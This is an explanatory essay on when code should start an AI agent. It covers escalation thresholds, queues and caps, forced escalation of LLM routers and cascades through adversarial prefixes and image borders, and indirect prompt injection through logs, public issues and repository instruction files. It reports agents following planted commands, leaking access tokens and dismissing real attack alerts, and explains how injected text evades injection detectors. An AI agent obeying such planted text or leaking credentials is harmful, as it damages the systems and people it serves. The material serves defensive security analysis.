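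*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) tested three small models on a repeated tool call that failed at rates from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 1 call in 20 failed, and levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. Explanation length is a poor measure of attention, so this is at most a hint that long stretches without failures affect a model.

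**Run costs.** The lower threshold adds 4,000 runs and finds four more exceptions. At $2 a run, each extra exception costs $2,000 to find. It would cost far less to have a model judge one prepared alert without searching for more evidence. Canale paid between $0.0008 and $0.009 per alert for this. At a cent a run, each extra exception would cost $10.

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of the agent's mistakes. If the agent mishandles 5% of the 3,996 additional false alarms, it makes about 200 new errors at $50 each. The company would lose about $10,000 a day to prevent four errors that would have cost $200 in total.

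**Harmful actions.** The example agent has a 0.1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage on each run. The company should therefore expect about one such incident a day at 1,094 runs a day, and about five at 5,094 runs, nearly all on invoices with nothing wrong. A read-only agent avoids most of this damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own.

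An agent that knows most alarms are false has good reason to doubt each one. Suppose it finds evidence that is ten times as likely in a real exception as in a false alarm. At the original threshold, this evidence raises the odds that the case is real from 95:999 to 950:999, a chance of 49%. At the lower threshold, the same evidence gives a chance of only 17%. The agent is therefore more likely to dismiss a real exception at the lower threshold, even though it isn't tired and its reasoning is correct.

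Real agents also dismiss cases for worse reasons. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave 1,247 alerts to agents that could search the logs. They tested five common agent designs, all built on GPT-4.1, an older model. Every design dismissed at least 40% of the 225 alerts that came from attacks.

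The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, and 30% when at least one search returned a record. Empty searches made almost no difference for harmless alerts, because the agents dismissed nearly all of them anyway. Four of the five designs also gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissal ends the investigation. Asking an agent to review its own conclusion made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

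Newer models have the same weakness. In Canale's simulation, two Gemini models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the code had detected. Gemini 4 had the better result, with 12.

Training can make a model more likely to dismiss alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of +1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned +0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. At the invoice trigger's precision of 8.7%, a model with this reward would do best to close every case unread. In all six training runs, the share of attacks the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86% for attack types it had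 not seen in training. Canale considers the reward a likely cause but could not test this directly.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly. But half of those alerts were attacks, so the test doesn't show how the model behaves when almost every alarm is false. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 50 harmless alerts, but by the 3/n rule its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. On a second set with only five attacks, it caught four.

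No source here reports a controlled trial of agents sorting live alarms at a realistic base rate. *Beyond Human Error* reports that most of the evidence for using AI to filter medical alerts comes from simulations, and calls for trials to check that filtering is as safe as leaving alerts unfiltered.

If the invoice agent dismisses 40% of the real exceptions it sees, the company catches 57 of the day's 100 at the original threshold and 59 at the lower one. Cutting wrongful dismissals to 3% would raise the total to 92 without any change to the trigger. Tsegai and colleagues achieved about that rate by changing how the agents worked. Their system could dismiss an alert only if it found positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or had searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the case. One agent proposed a verdict, a second challenged it and a third decided. The system missed 3.1%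 of attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless ones. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test. If they made up only 0.1%, about 92% of the system's escalations would be false at the same error rates.

A designer can also limit in code which alerts the model may dismiss. In Canale's recommended design, the riskiest alerts go straight to people, and the model can close the others only if it states at least 90% confidence. Of 127 attacks that the code detected, 102 reached people regardless of the model's decision, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it dismissed 4 of 23. The confidence rule does little to restrain models that always state high confidence, and every model that Canale fine-tuned gave 90% confidence on every answer.

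Suppose the agent correctly classifies 95% of real cases and 95% of false alarms. At the original threshold, a clerk receives 140 reports a day, of which 64% are real, which is much better than reading 1,094 invoices of which 9% are real. At the lower threshold, the clerk receives 344 reports, of which only 27% are real. At five minutes per report, the work grows from about 12 hours a day to about 29, and the clerk is again at risk of alert fatigue.

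Some evidence suggests that agents help the people who read alarms. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts with an AI agent investigated simulated alerts 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurately than analysts without one. The study had more than 140 participants, according to *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025), but the alliance ran it with Dropzone AI, which sells the agent.

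Human reviewers may miss a wrong explanation even when they reach the right verdict. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts at one European security operations center reviewed six cases based on real alarms. They correctly judged whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. If an agent correctly reports a problem but blames the wrong system, a human reviewer might approve a fix that does nothing.

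The argument for a low threshold therefore fails even if agents never tire, because catching four more exceptions doesn't justify the runs, the agent's mistakes and the clerk's time.

### Queues near full capacity

The calculations so far assume that agents can start work on every case immediately. In practice, model providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and companies limit their own spending. When cases arrive faster than agents can finish them, some have to wait.

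Delays grow sharply as a system approaches full capacity. Suppose the company's agents can complete 50 runs an hour, and treat them as one server with a single queue. If cases arrive at random and runs vary widely in length, the standard formula for the average time from escalation to completion is 60/(50 − λ) minutes, where λ is the number of escalations per hour:

| Escalations per hour | Share of capacity used | Average time to completion |
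|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 2.4 minutes |
| 40 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 12 minutes |
| 48 | 96% | 30 minutes |
| 49 | 98% | 1 hour |

The original threshold produces 1,094 escalations a day, or about 46 an hour, and an average time of 14 minutes. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, escalations rise to almost 50 an hour and the average time climbs towards four hours. At 60 an hour, the backlog grows by ten cases every hour, so there is no stable average. After eight hours, a new case waits more than an hour and a half.

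A four-hour delay doesn't matter for an invoice due next month, but it costs about $24,000 for a payment service that is losing $100 a minute. A team that handles both should therefore put urgent cases first or give them a separate queue.

Canale compared three ways for detection software to handle more events than it can process. Queueing every event missed no attacks but left the software hours or days behind. Dropping events kept the delay to about a minute but missed attacks in proportion to the events dropped. The third method discarded only one layer of performance logs, which made up 14% of events and had contributed nothing measurable to detection. It missed no attacks but couldn't prevent delays once the remaining events exceeded capacity.

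### Removing duplicates and repeated alarms

Many escalations have the same cause. If a supplier changes its file format and 5,000 invoices fail the match, an agent might be able to explain all the failures by examining a few examples in one run. *Deduplication* groups cases that share a key, such as the supplier and the failed check, and escalates each group once.

Kiro deduplicates later. Somarouthu describes a shared record that accepts only the first report of an incident, so when ten agents investigate the same incident in parallel, the team responsible gets one ticket. The company still pays for all ten investigations. To avoid the extra nine, the program would have to recognise the duplicates before starting the agents, when it knows less about the cause.

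If the program groups invoices by supplier and failed check, a fraudulent invoice that fails the same check during the format change joins the group, and the agent may never read it. Adding the bank account to the grouping key would keep that invoice separate.

Duplicate alerts can also protect against an agent's mistakes. In Canale's first test of the recommended design, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but no attack went undetected because each attack had also set off another alert that stayed open. If a program had merged those alerts, the model would have had only one chance to catch each attack.

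An alarm on a count can also fire repeatedly for one problem. Suppose an alarm starts the agent when more than 50 invoices an hour fail to match, and the hourly counts are 48, 52, 49, 53, 47 and 51. With a single threshold of 50, the alarm turns on three times and starts three runs. It would start only one if it stayed on until the count fell below 30. Engineers call using separate on and off thresholds *hysteresis*. But a second, unrelated problem that begins while the alarm is on won't start a new run, so the agent should check again at intervals until the alarm clears.

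### How a cap turns needless escalations into missed ones

A *cap* limits the number of runs in a period. It protects the budget and limits the damage the agent can do, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases that need attention. Suppose the company caps the agent at 1,200 runs a day, enough for the usual 1,094. Then the supplier changes its file format, and 5,000 more invoices fail the match.

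The trigger now selects 6,094 invoices, but the daily cap lets the agent take only a fifth of them. If the program chooses at random, about 19 of the 95 real exceptions reach the agent. The other 76 are missed, in addition to the five that the trigger had already missed. If the program takes cases in order of arrival, and the 5,000 arrive just after the daily count resets, they use up the cap and none of the 95 reach the agent.

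The damage depends on what the program does with the invoices above the cap. If it pays them, it also pays the ones with real errors. If it holds them, the money is safe, but 4,894 invoices, most of them correct, are paid late. Sending them to clerks at $12 each would cost almost $59,000, and clerks can also review only so many. Holding is usually the safer default for payments, but with an alarm on a failing server there may be nothing to hold. In that case, the system should at least alert a person that the cap has been reached.

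Someone could also cause a flood of escalations on purpose. A dishonest supplier might submit thousands of invoices with small discrepancies, wait until the agent has used up its runs, and then send the fraudulent one. The supplier wouldn't need to deceive the agent, but would need to force many escalations. That takes little skill when a 2% price difference makes an invoice fail the match.

A flood can hide real cases even without a cap. Canale's code gave less weight to rules that fired often, including one that flagged programs that had never run on a machine before. When the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, that rule lost most of its weight, and the code went from catching 70% of attacks by new malicious programs to catching 5%. Ordinary growth can have a similar effect. One design's detection rate fell from 62% to 32% when the number of people and the traffic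 both grew tenfold but the limit stayed at ten false alarms a day.

Ranking cases by score instead of order of arrival lets the agent read the worst ones first. This helps when a flood of false alarms consists of mild discrepancies, but fails when the false alarms score as badly as the real exceptions, which an attacker can arrange.

*Per-source quotas* limit how much of the agent's capacity any one source can use. With a quota of 20 runs per supplier per day, the format change uses at most 20 runs, the total stays below 1,200, and every other supplier's invoices reach the agent as usual. An attacker who can create many identities can get around the quota. If anyone can register as a supplier with only an email address, 250 false suppliers can use 5,000 runs a day. The company should count runs against something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a supplier record that a clerk has approved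 and linked to a verified bank account.

*Reserved capacity* sets aside runs for the cases that matter most. If the company keeps 300 of its 1,200 runs for invoices above $5,000, a flood of small invoices can't use them, but a sender can still exhaust them with large invoices because the sender chooses the amount. A reserve for suppliers with several years of payment history is harder to exhaust, but it leaves new suppliers to compete for the remaining runs.

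Suppliers can also exploit quotas. A supplier that knows about the limit of 20 can send 20 invoices with trivial errors and then a fraudulent one, which the agent won't read that day. If the program pays invoices above the quota, it will pay the fraudulent one unread. The program should hold invoices above the quota instead, and a clerk should review a random few, since it is unusual for a supplier to suddenly exceed its quota.

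## Inputs that force a learned trigger to escalate

A dishonest supplier can flood the invoice agent with price mismatches only by submitting invoices that don't match their orders. A trigger with a learned score can be easier to set off, because the score depends on patterns in a text or image that may have little to do with the case. An attacker can add something that raises the score without changing the request itself. The result is a *forced escalation*, a needless escalation that someone causes on purpose.

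Most of the evidence comes from systems that choose between two language models. A *router* is a classifier that reads a request and picks a cheap or an expensive model before either has answered. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *control plane* for routers and any other component that decides which models run. A control plane has *integrity* if users can't subvert its decisions through what they write.

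The definition starts from the operator's policy, which might be that the expensive model handles at most a share ε of requests. Let i be 1 for a request that goes to the expensive model and 0 for any other. Over n requests, the policy is

(i₁ + i₂ + … + iₙ)/n ≤ ε

An attack succeeds if it breaks this limit. Most attacks on language models are meant to change an answer, but this one is meant to change which model runs, and the attacker may want the expensive model's answer unaltered. Making both models robust therefore doesn't protect the router.

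### Two motives

The simpler motive is to run up the victim's bill. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, use illustrative prices at which a typical request costs $0.0006 on a small model and $0.015 on a frontier model, or 25 times as much. If the router sends a share φ of requests to the frontier model, the average cost per request is

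0.015φ + 0.0006(1 − φ)

At φ = 5%, this is $0.00132. If an attacker forced every request to the frontier model, the cost would be about 11 times as high. At φ = 50%, it would not quite double. The more money a router saves, the larger the factor by which an attack can raise the cost. Few attackers control all of a service's traffic, but at φ = 5%, one who sends a tenth of it can still double the bill.

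The invoice company has even more to lose, because its code costs almost nothing to run and its agent costs $2 a run. A supplier who forced 1,000 escalations would nearly double the day's agent bill of $2,188.

The other motive is to get the expensive model at the cheap price, which Shafran and colleagues call *arbitrage*. Suppose a service charges $0.002 per request and spends an average of $0.00132, for a profit of $0.00068. A user who forces a request to the expensive model gets $0.015 worth of computing for $0.002. The service loses $0.013, as much as it earns on 19 ordinary requests. This user needs a good answer, so whatever raises the router's score must not make the expensive model's answer worse.

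### How one prefix can work on any request

A router's score usually estimates how difficult a request is, and requests at or above the threshold go to the expensive model. The router has to be small and fast, or running it would use up the savings. It learns which text features tend to accompany difficult requests, but an easy request can have them too.

Shafran and colleagues used an automated search to find short strings that a router scores as very difficult even with no request attached. The router scores the whole text at once, so putting such a string before an easy request raises the combined score. In a hypothetical example with a threshold of 0.50, an easy request might score 0.20, the string alone 0.90, and the two together 0.65. The combined score is often lower than the string's own, but it only has to reach the threshold. The attacker runs the search once and can then use the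 same prefix on requests they have never seen.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how one router represents such requests internally. Easy requests with a prefix clustered close to genuinely complex requests and well apart from ordinary easy ones. The prefix has little effect on the expensive model. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, its responses occasionally mentioned a jumble of characters before answering the question.

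Shafran and colleagues tried four wordings that told the router a request was complex, and these mostly failed. On school maths questions, all four had the opposite effect on one router, which then sent every question to the cheap model. A few combinations worked, including one wording that escalated almost every request on another router. A classifier doesn't follow instructions, so an instruction only shifts the score as any other added text would. Even random strings rerouted between 6% and 97% of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model, depending on the router and the type of question. A badly garbled document might therefore cause a needless escalation without any attacker.

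### Results on four open routers

Shafran and colleagues attacked four published routers that work in different ways. For each type of question, they set the threshold so that about half of the requests would go to the expensive model. They then added prefixes and counted how many of the requests bound for the cheap model went to the expensive one instead:

| How the router scores a request | Open-ended questions | Multiple-choice questions | School maths |
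|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past requests | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Learned match between requests and models | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Small text classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

These figures are for an attacker who can read the router's scores while searching for a prefix. No request moved the other way, so the attacker can add the prefix to every request without working out which ones need it.

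The prefixes did little damage to the answers. On the maths questions, where the expensive model was much better, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Scores barely changed on the other two sets, where the models were about equally good. The models were small and are now old, but a smaller test with GPT-4 as the expensive model gave a similar result: maths accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

A threshold that sends half of all requests to the expensive model is lenient. A router that escalates only 5% may be harder to force into escalating, but each successful attack would raise its operator's costs by a larger proportion.

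### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker often can't see the target router's scores, so Shafran and colleagues built prefixes on one router and used them on another. The prefixes still rerouted an average of 70% of the requests bound for the cheap model. The routers had been trained on the same data, which probably helped the prefixes transfer.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader measurement study on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the expensive model. On maths questions, attackers who could read the routers' scores rerouted 86% to 99% of requests. Attackers who couldn't read the scores had a language model summarise what complex requests have in common and write a readable prefix from the summary. They rerouted 41% to 90%. An attacker with no access to the routers would probably do worse, because the researchers had used the same four routers to pick the complex requests.

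Zhang and colleagues also found that raising costs was easier than the reverse attack, which sends requests to the cheaper model. They suggest that adding text of any kind tends to make a request look more complex.

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried their prefixes on commercial routers, whose workings they couldn't see:

| Service | Share sent to the expensive model before the attack | Share of the remaining requests rerouted | Cost after the attack |
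|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | not reported |
| OpenRouter | 4% | all or none, depending on the prefix | over 8 times as high when all moved |

On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 prefixes sent every question to GPT-4o and the others had no effect. An attacker would need to try only a few to find one that worked. OpenRouter's cost rose much more than Unify's, as the formula predicts for a service that had been sending so few questions to its expensive model. The test used only 72 questions, and all three services may have changed since.

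### Making a cheap model lose confidence

A cascade calls the expensive model only after the cheap model has answered with low confidence, so text that merely looks difficult may not be enough to trigger escalation. The attacker has to make the cheap model less certain while keeping the question answerable for the expensive one.

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a patterned border trained to force escalation when placed around an image. The original picture stays visible in the middle, slightly reduced. The cheap model is confident when it gives almost all the probability to one possible next token, so the border makes it spread the probability more evenly.

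The researchers did not simply aim for maximum uncertainty. They trained the border to produce a flattened copy of the model's normal probabilities, in proportion to

p^(1/T), with T greater than 1

where p is a token's normal probability. At T = 2, for example, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The tokens keep their order, so the cheap model still tends to favour the same answer but with less confidence.

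Because the border changes the probabilities themselves, the attacker doesn't need to know which confidence measure the cascade uses. Liu and colleagues tested three. The first is the probability of the chosen answer. The second is the typical probability of a token across the whole response (the geometric mean). The third asks the model the same question five times and measures how much the wording of its responses overlaps. On a set of questions about images from many academic subjects, all three fell in both of the small models tested:

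| Confidence measure | Gemma4-E2B, before and after | Qwen3-VL-2B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Typical probability of a token | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Overlap between five responses | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

Combining these measures would therefore add little protection.

The researchers set each threshold so that the cascade would escalate a chosen share of ordinary images. With the border, it escalated close to 100% of images at most settings, even when the chosen share was small. Blurring the image had almost no effect, and an instruction that made the model question its own answer had only a moderate effect. The attacker also got better answers. On a general test of image understanding, a Gemma cascade that normally escalated 10% of questions went from 74% correct to 90%.

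A border trained on one set of questions worked almost as well on two others. The attacker needs access to token probabilities from the cheap model or a similar model in the same family. This is realistic because many small models are free to download.

Three standard ways of cleaning up an image failed to stop the attack. Reducing the number of colours had little effect. Random noise weakened the attack only when the cascade normally escalated few images. JPEG compression helped most but did not restore normal behaviour. The paper does not report any test of cropping the edges, an obvious defence against a border. Cropping might not be enough, since a pattern spread across the whole image worked nearly as well, with 86% of answers correct compared with 90% for the border.

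An invoice company that uses a small model to read scanned invoices could be open to this attack, because the scans come from suppliers. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions and did not test confidence that a model states in words. The attack also needs a clean digital file, and nobody has shown that the pattern would survive printing and rescanning.

### A detector and its error rates

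Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that screens requests before they reach the router. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones, using a small network trained on pairs of requests to predict whether both belong to the same class. The detector blocks the new request if the network predicts different classes in most of the comparisons. Screening takes about 9 milliseconds.

In its main tests, the detector classified at least 99% of requests correctly, and the paper reports an average false alarm rate below 2.5% (below 4% in its conclusion). A simpler version that judged each request on its own flagged more than 85% of ordinary multiple-choice and maths questions as attacks, so comparing pairs helped a great deal. That failure suggests that a company should measure false alarms on its own documents before relying on a detector trained on chat questions.

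Half of the requests in these tests were attacks, a far larger share than most companies would see. If 100 of the day's 100,000 invoices carried an attack prefix, a detector with a 2.5% false-alarm rate would catch them but also flag about 2,500 legitimate invoices.

The invoice company can avoid most of these false alarms by screening only the invoices its trigger selects. A prefix that doesn't cause an escalation costs the company almost nothing, so it doesn't need to be found. On a normal day, the trigger selects 1,094 invoices. Some are unusual, and the detector makes more mistakes on unusual requests. In a test on genuinely complex requests, it wrongly flagged about 4%. At that rate, it would flag 44 of the 1,094 invoices, including about four of the 95 real exceptions.

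Suppose the company leaves flagged invoices in the code, the detector catches every attack, and each missed exception costs $50. The detector's value then depends on how many attacks there are:

| Forced escalations a day | Invoices flagged | Saved on agent runs | Cost of missed exceptions | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | $88 | $190 | −$102 |
| 100 | 144 | $288 | $190 | $98 |
| 5,000 | 5,044 | $10,088 | $190 | $9,898 |

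The detector starts to pay for itself at about 50 forced escalations a day, so the company could leave it off until escalations rise suddenly.

All of this assumes that attackers don't adapt. The detector's tests used new prefixes, but they came from the same three methods that had produced its training examples. Zhang and colleagues also let attackers search for prefixes that would fool both the router and the detector. Attackers who saw only the detector's score never succeeded, but those with full access to its internal workings succeeded on 26% to 32% of requests, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who sent 5,000 invoices would still get 1,500 of them to the agent, more than the agent's daily limit of 1,200 runs. The company should therefore keep the detector's internal workings secret.

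### Why filtering out unnatural text fails

Many of the prefixes are gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject unnatural-looking text. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. For one router, Shafran and colleagues found that a perplexity limit could catch 97% of requests with their original prefixes, with 3% false alarms.

They then searched for prefixes with perplexity close to that of ordinary requests. In the test they illustrate, the same limit caught none of the new requests. The new prefixes were usually less effective, but they still rerouted between 51% and 100% of requests bound for the cheap model. The readable prefixes in the study by Zhang and colleagues got past a perplexity filter every time, with no special effort to evade it.

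The filter fails because fluent text, not just gibberish, can raise a router's score if it resembles a complex request. Honest requests also vary in how natural they look, so the filter needs a high limit to accept them all. When Zhang and colleagues set the limit high enough to accept every ordinary request in their data, the filter missed all the gibberish prefixes on multiple-choice questions. Invoices full of part numbers and abbreviations would probably need an even higher limit.

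Zhang and colleagues tested a defence in which four routers vote, but the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time because the same prefixes fooled most of the routers. Having a large language model check or rewrite each request might remove a prefix, but it would add to every request the kind of model call that the router exists to avoid. Shafran and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each user, adjusted to keep that user's share of expensive requests steady. An attacker can get around this by creating many accounts, as with quotas for suppliers. Fixing the share across all users would keep the bill steady, but forced escalations would crowd out legitimate ones, as they do under a daily cap.

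### Learned decisions inside ordinary programs

Routers and cascades choose between models, but some ordinary programs now use a learned score to choose their own next step. Jev, a *decision model* from TypeSafe AI, answers a developer's question about a text with a choice or a score and a probability, and writes no prose. *DICE* (2026) explains that software can use these confidence estimates to decide when to act and when to request review.

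In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 228 open-source programs in which outside text could reach a Jev decision. They had another language model write misleading text for each program and improve it after seeing the result. The program's decision changed in 81.5% of 2,273 tests. For example, in a trading program with a confidence threshold of 0.5, the added text lowered Jev's confidence in some bad market news from 0.70 to 0.16, so the program ignored the news.

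The 81.5% includes changes in any direction, so it isn't a rate of forced escalation. Some of the added texts also contained forged approvals or test results that might mislead a careful person too, so not every changed decision shows a flaw specific to the model. The result still matters for escalation because it shows how often outside text can move a learned score across a threshold in real code. Standard defences helped little on a smaller set of tests. The best one, which marks where outside text begins and ends, reduced the share of changed decisions from 78.7% to 68.9%.

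*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) used a stricter test in which the added text never mentioned the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. Common injected instructions changed no correct answer in 10,240 comparisons. But an automated search found one short ending for each of nine sets of documents, and these endings turned a correct "yes" into "no" on 43% of documents that the search had not used. One ending also worked on at least 90% of the documents in five other sets, each with a different question. As with routers, resistance to plain instructions is weak evidence of resistance to text found by a search.

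Jev's speed makes such a search practical. About 2,000 queries took roughly two minutes and cost around ten cents. Any trigger cheap enough to run on every case is also cheap to probe if outsiders can see its scores. A company can make the search harder by keeping the scores private and limiting how many cases each sender can submit.

### Triggers made of plain rules

Shafran and colleagues see no reason to expect a rule-based router to resist attack better than a learned one, though they didn't test any rule-based routers. They are right that rules offer little protection against forced escalation. Attacks on rules can work without a search or any knowledge of machine learning. For example, a supplier who knows about the 2% price tolerance can charge 3% too much. Someone can also crash a file reader with a malformed file, or send 51 mismatches in an hour to set off an alarm with a limit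 of 50.

The hidden prefixes and borders don't work against rules that read only structured fields. No wording in an invoice's description field can change the result of the three-way match. To force an escalation, the supplier has to create a real discrepancy, which may delay its own payment. The record then shows the discrepancy, such as a price 3% over the order. When a prefix causes a learned trigger to escalate, the invoice can be correct in every field, and the log may show only a high score.

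Rules are also easier to repair. If a supplier keeps sending invoices that are 3% too high, an engineer can change the code to return them for correction without starting the agent. With a learned score, the engineer has to retrain the model or add a detector, and the attacker can then search for a new prefix.

A company that uses both kinds of trigger could let the learned score start the agent only when a structured field also shows something unusual, such as a new bank account or an amount far above the supplier's average. An attacker would then have to change something the code can check. But the company would miss the exceptions that only the learned score can find, so it should first count how many of its past escalations had nothing unusual in those fields.

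## Outsiders who set off an agent that holds permissions

Some attackers force an escalation only to raise the bill or to use a better model. Others want to control what the agent does, because it can release payments, change servers or publish software.

### The argument that a code trigger protects the agent

Putting ordinary code in front of an agent seems to shield it from outsiders:

1. Nobody can talk a fixed rule into anything.
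2. The agent runs only when the code starts it.
3. An outsider therefore can't reach the agent.

An outsider can set off the agent by causing the event the code responds to. A supplier can do this by charging 3% too much, and anyone who can reach a website can do it by requesting pages that don't exist until an error alarm goes off. The code then passes the case to the agent, including anything the outsider wrote in it. A note on the supplier's invoice has no effect on the code's matching check, but the agent may read it.

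In a *prompt injection*, someone who controls part of a language model's input tries to replace the model's task with one of their own. The attack is indirect if they plant their instructions in material the model will read later, such as a web page or a log. It can work because the model receives both its instructions and the case it is handling as text, and may treat a sentence in the case as an instruction.

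The argument does hold if outsiders can't cause the event. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on live projects they had set up on GitHub, a service that hosts software and can start programs when something happens in a project. In one workflow, failed automated tests started an agent that read the error log and repaired the code. The researchers used the project owner's account to submit a test with instructions planted in its error message. The agent followed them in all five runs and attached an existing release label to unreviewed code. The same attack from an outsider's account never started the agent, because the trigger checked a field that GitHub leaves empty for outsiders' changes.

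An alarm with few false positives is not necessarily safe from outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an agent that investigates whenever someone touches a decoy storage area. Employees have no reason to open the decoy, so almost every alarm is worth investigating, but intruders therefore start most of the runs, and the logs record file names that the intruders choose. The paper recommends separating user-supplied text from fields that the cloud provider generates, but its prototype does this only when grouping events into sessions.

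### A false diagnosis in the server logs

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of such an attack. *AIOps* (AI for IT operations) means using AI to find and repair faults in computer systems.

The attacker sends faulty requests to a public website. Applications usually log a failed request along with the details that caused the failure, such as a username or page address, so the attacker's text ends up in the logs. The faulty requests also push the error count over an alarm's limit, which was 100 errors in 60 seconds in the experiment. The alarm starts an agent, which reads the logs to find out what went wrong. It finds the attacker's text, which gives a false explanation for the errors and suggests a harmful repair. The attacker needs no special access and doesn't need to know which model the agent uses.

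The researchers tried this on three demonstration applications, with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were to install software from a source the attacker controls, to return to a version with known security flaws, and to weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials:

| Condition | Success rate |
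|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Return to a flawed version | 93% |
| Install from the attacker's source | 88% |
| Weaken a security setting | 88% |

A trial counted as a success if the agent submitted the attacker's repair as its solution. The figures therefore measure how often the agent made a bad recommendation, which a person or another agent would still have to carry out. A separate model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

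The applications differed mainly in what they logged. The hotel site recorded only the addresses of requested pages, and encoding those addresses garbled the attacker's text. The shop produced many records that an outsider couldn't influence, so the agent was less likely to read the planted ones.

The researchers tried ten common wordings of ordinary prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, three times each, and none worked. The agent called the text malicious in about half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. The false diagnosis worked better because it looked like an answer to the question the agent was investigating.

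The planted text also got past software built to detect prompt injections. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of it, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. The text was written like an engineer's note, while all three tools check for text that resembles an attack.

The attack can succeed even when no alarm triggers the agent. In a further test, which used the agent and model that had been hardest to mislead, the agent inspected the system on a schedule, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

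### Whether newer models resist

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and some later ones resist planted commands much better. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models that could run commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

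Models sometimes noticed an attack and still acted on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it issued some other command that the test classed as dangerous. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had let it run.

Resistance also depends on how the text reaches the model. Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions from the project's owner. Isbarov and colleagues showed that an outsider can add such a file to a proposed change, and the agent reviewing the change may load it as if the owner had written it. Six of nine models refused every attempt to redirect them through a bug report or the description of a change. But seven of the nine followed harmful instructions in the file, including Gemini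 3.1 Pro, which had refused the same instructions elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack.

Each of these results rests on five runs. A model that resisted all five could still fail up to 43% of the time, and an attacker can try more than five times. Suppose a supplier finds a wording that makes the invoice agent change the supplier's bank details one time in ten. Over 20 invoices with that wording, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The earlier estimate of a 0.1% chance of damage per run was for accidental damage, so it doesn't apply to a supplier who chooses both the text and the discrepancy that starts the agent.

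### Public issues that started coding agents

Many software projects let anyone open an *issue*, a public report of a bug or a request. Some now start an agent for each new issue, to label or answer it. The trigger is plain code, and anyone with a free account can set it off.

In December 2025, Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* that Google's project for Gemini CLI, its command-line AI tool, had such an agent, which held access tokens and could edit issues. Daelman tested it on a private copy with test credentials, using an issue that complained about a login button and also contained instructions. The agent copied its tokens into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read in the real project. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Daelman's employer, the security company Aikido, counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with the same weakness, but it sells software that finds such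 flaws and has not published details of most of the cases.

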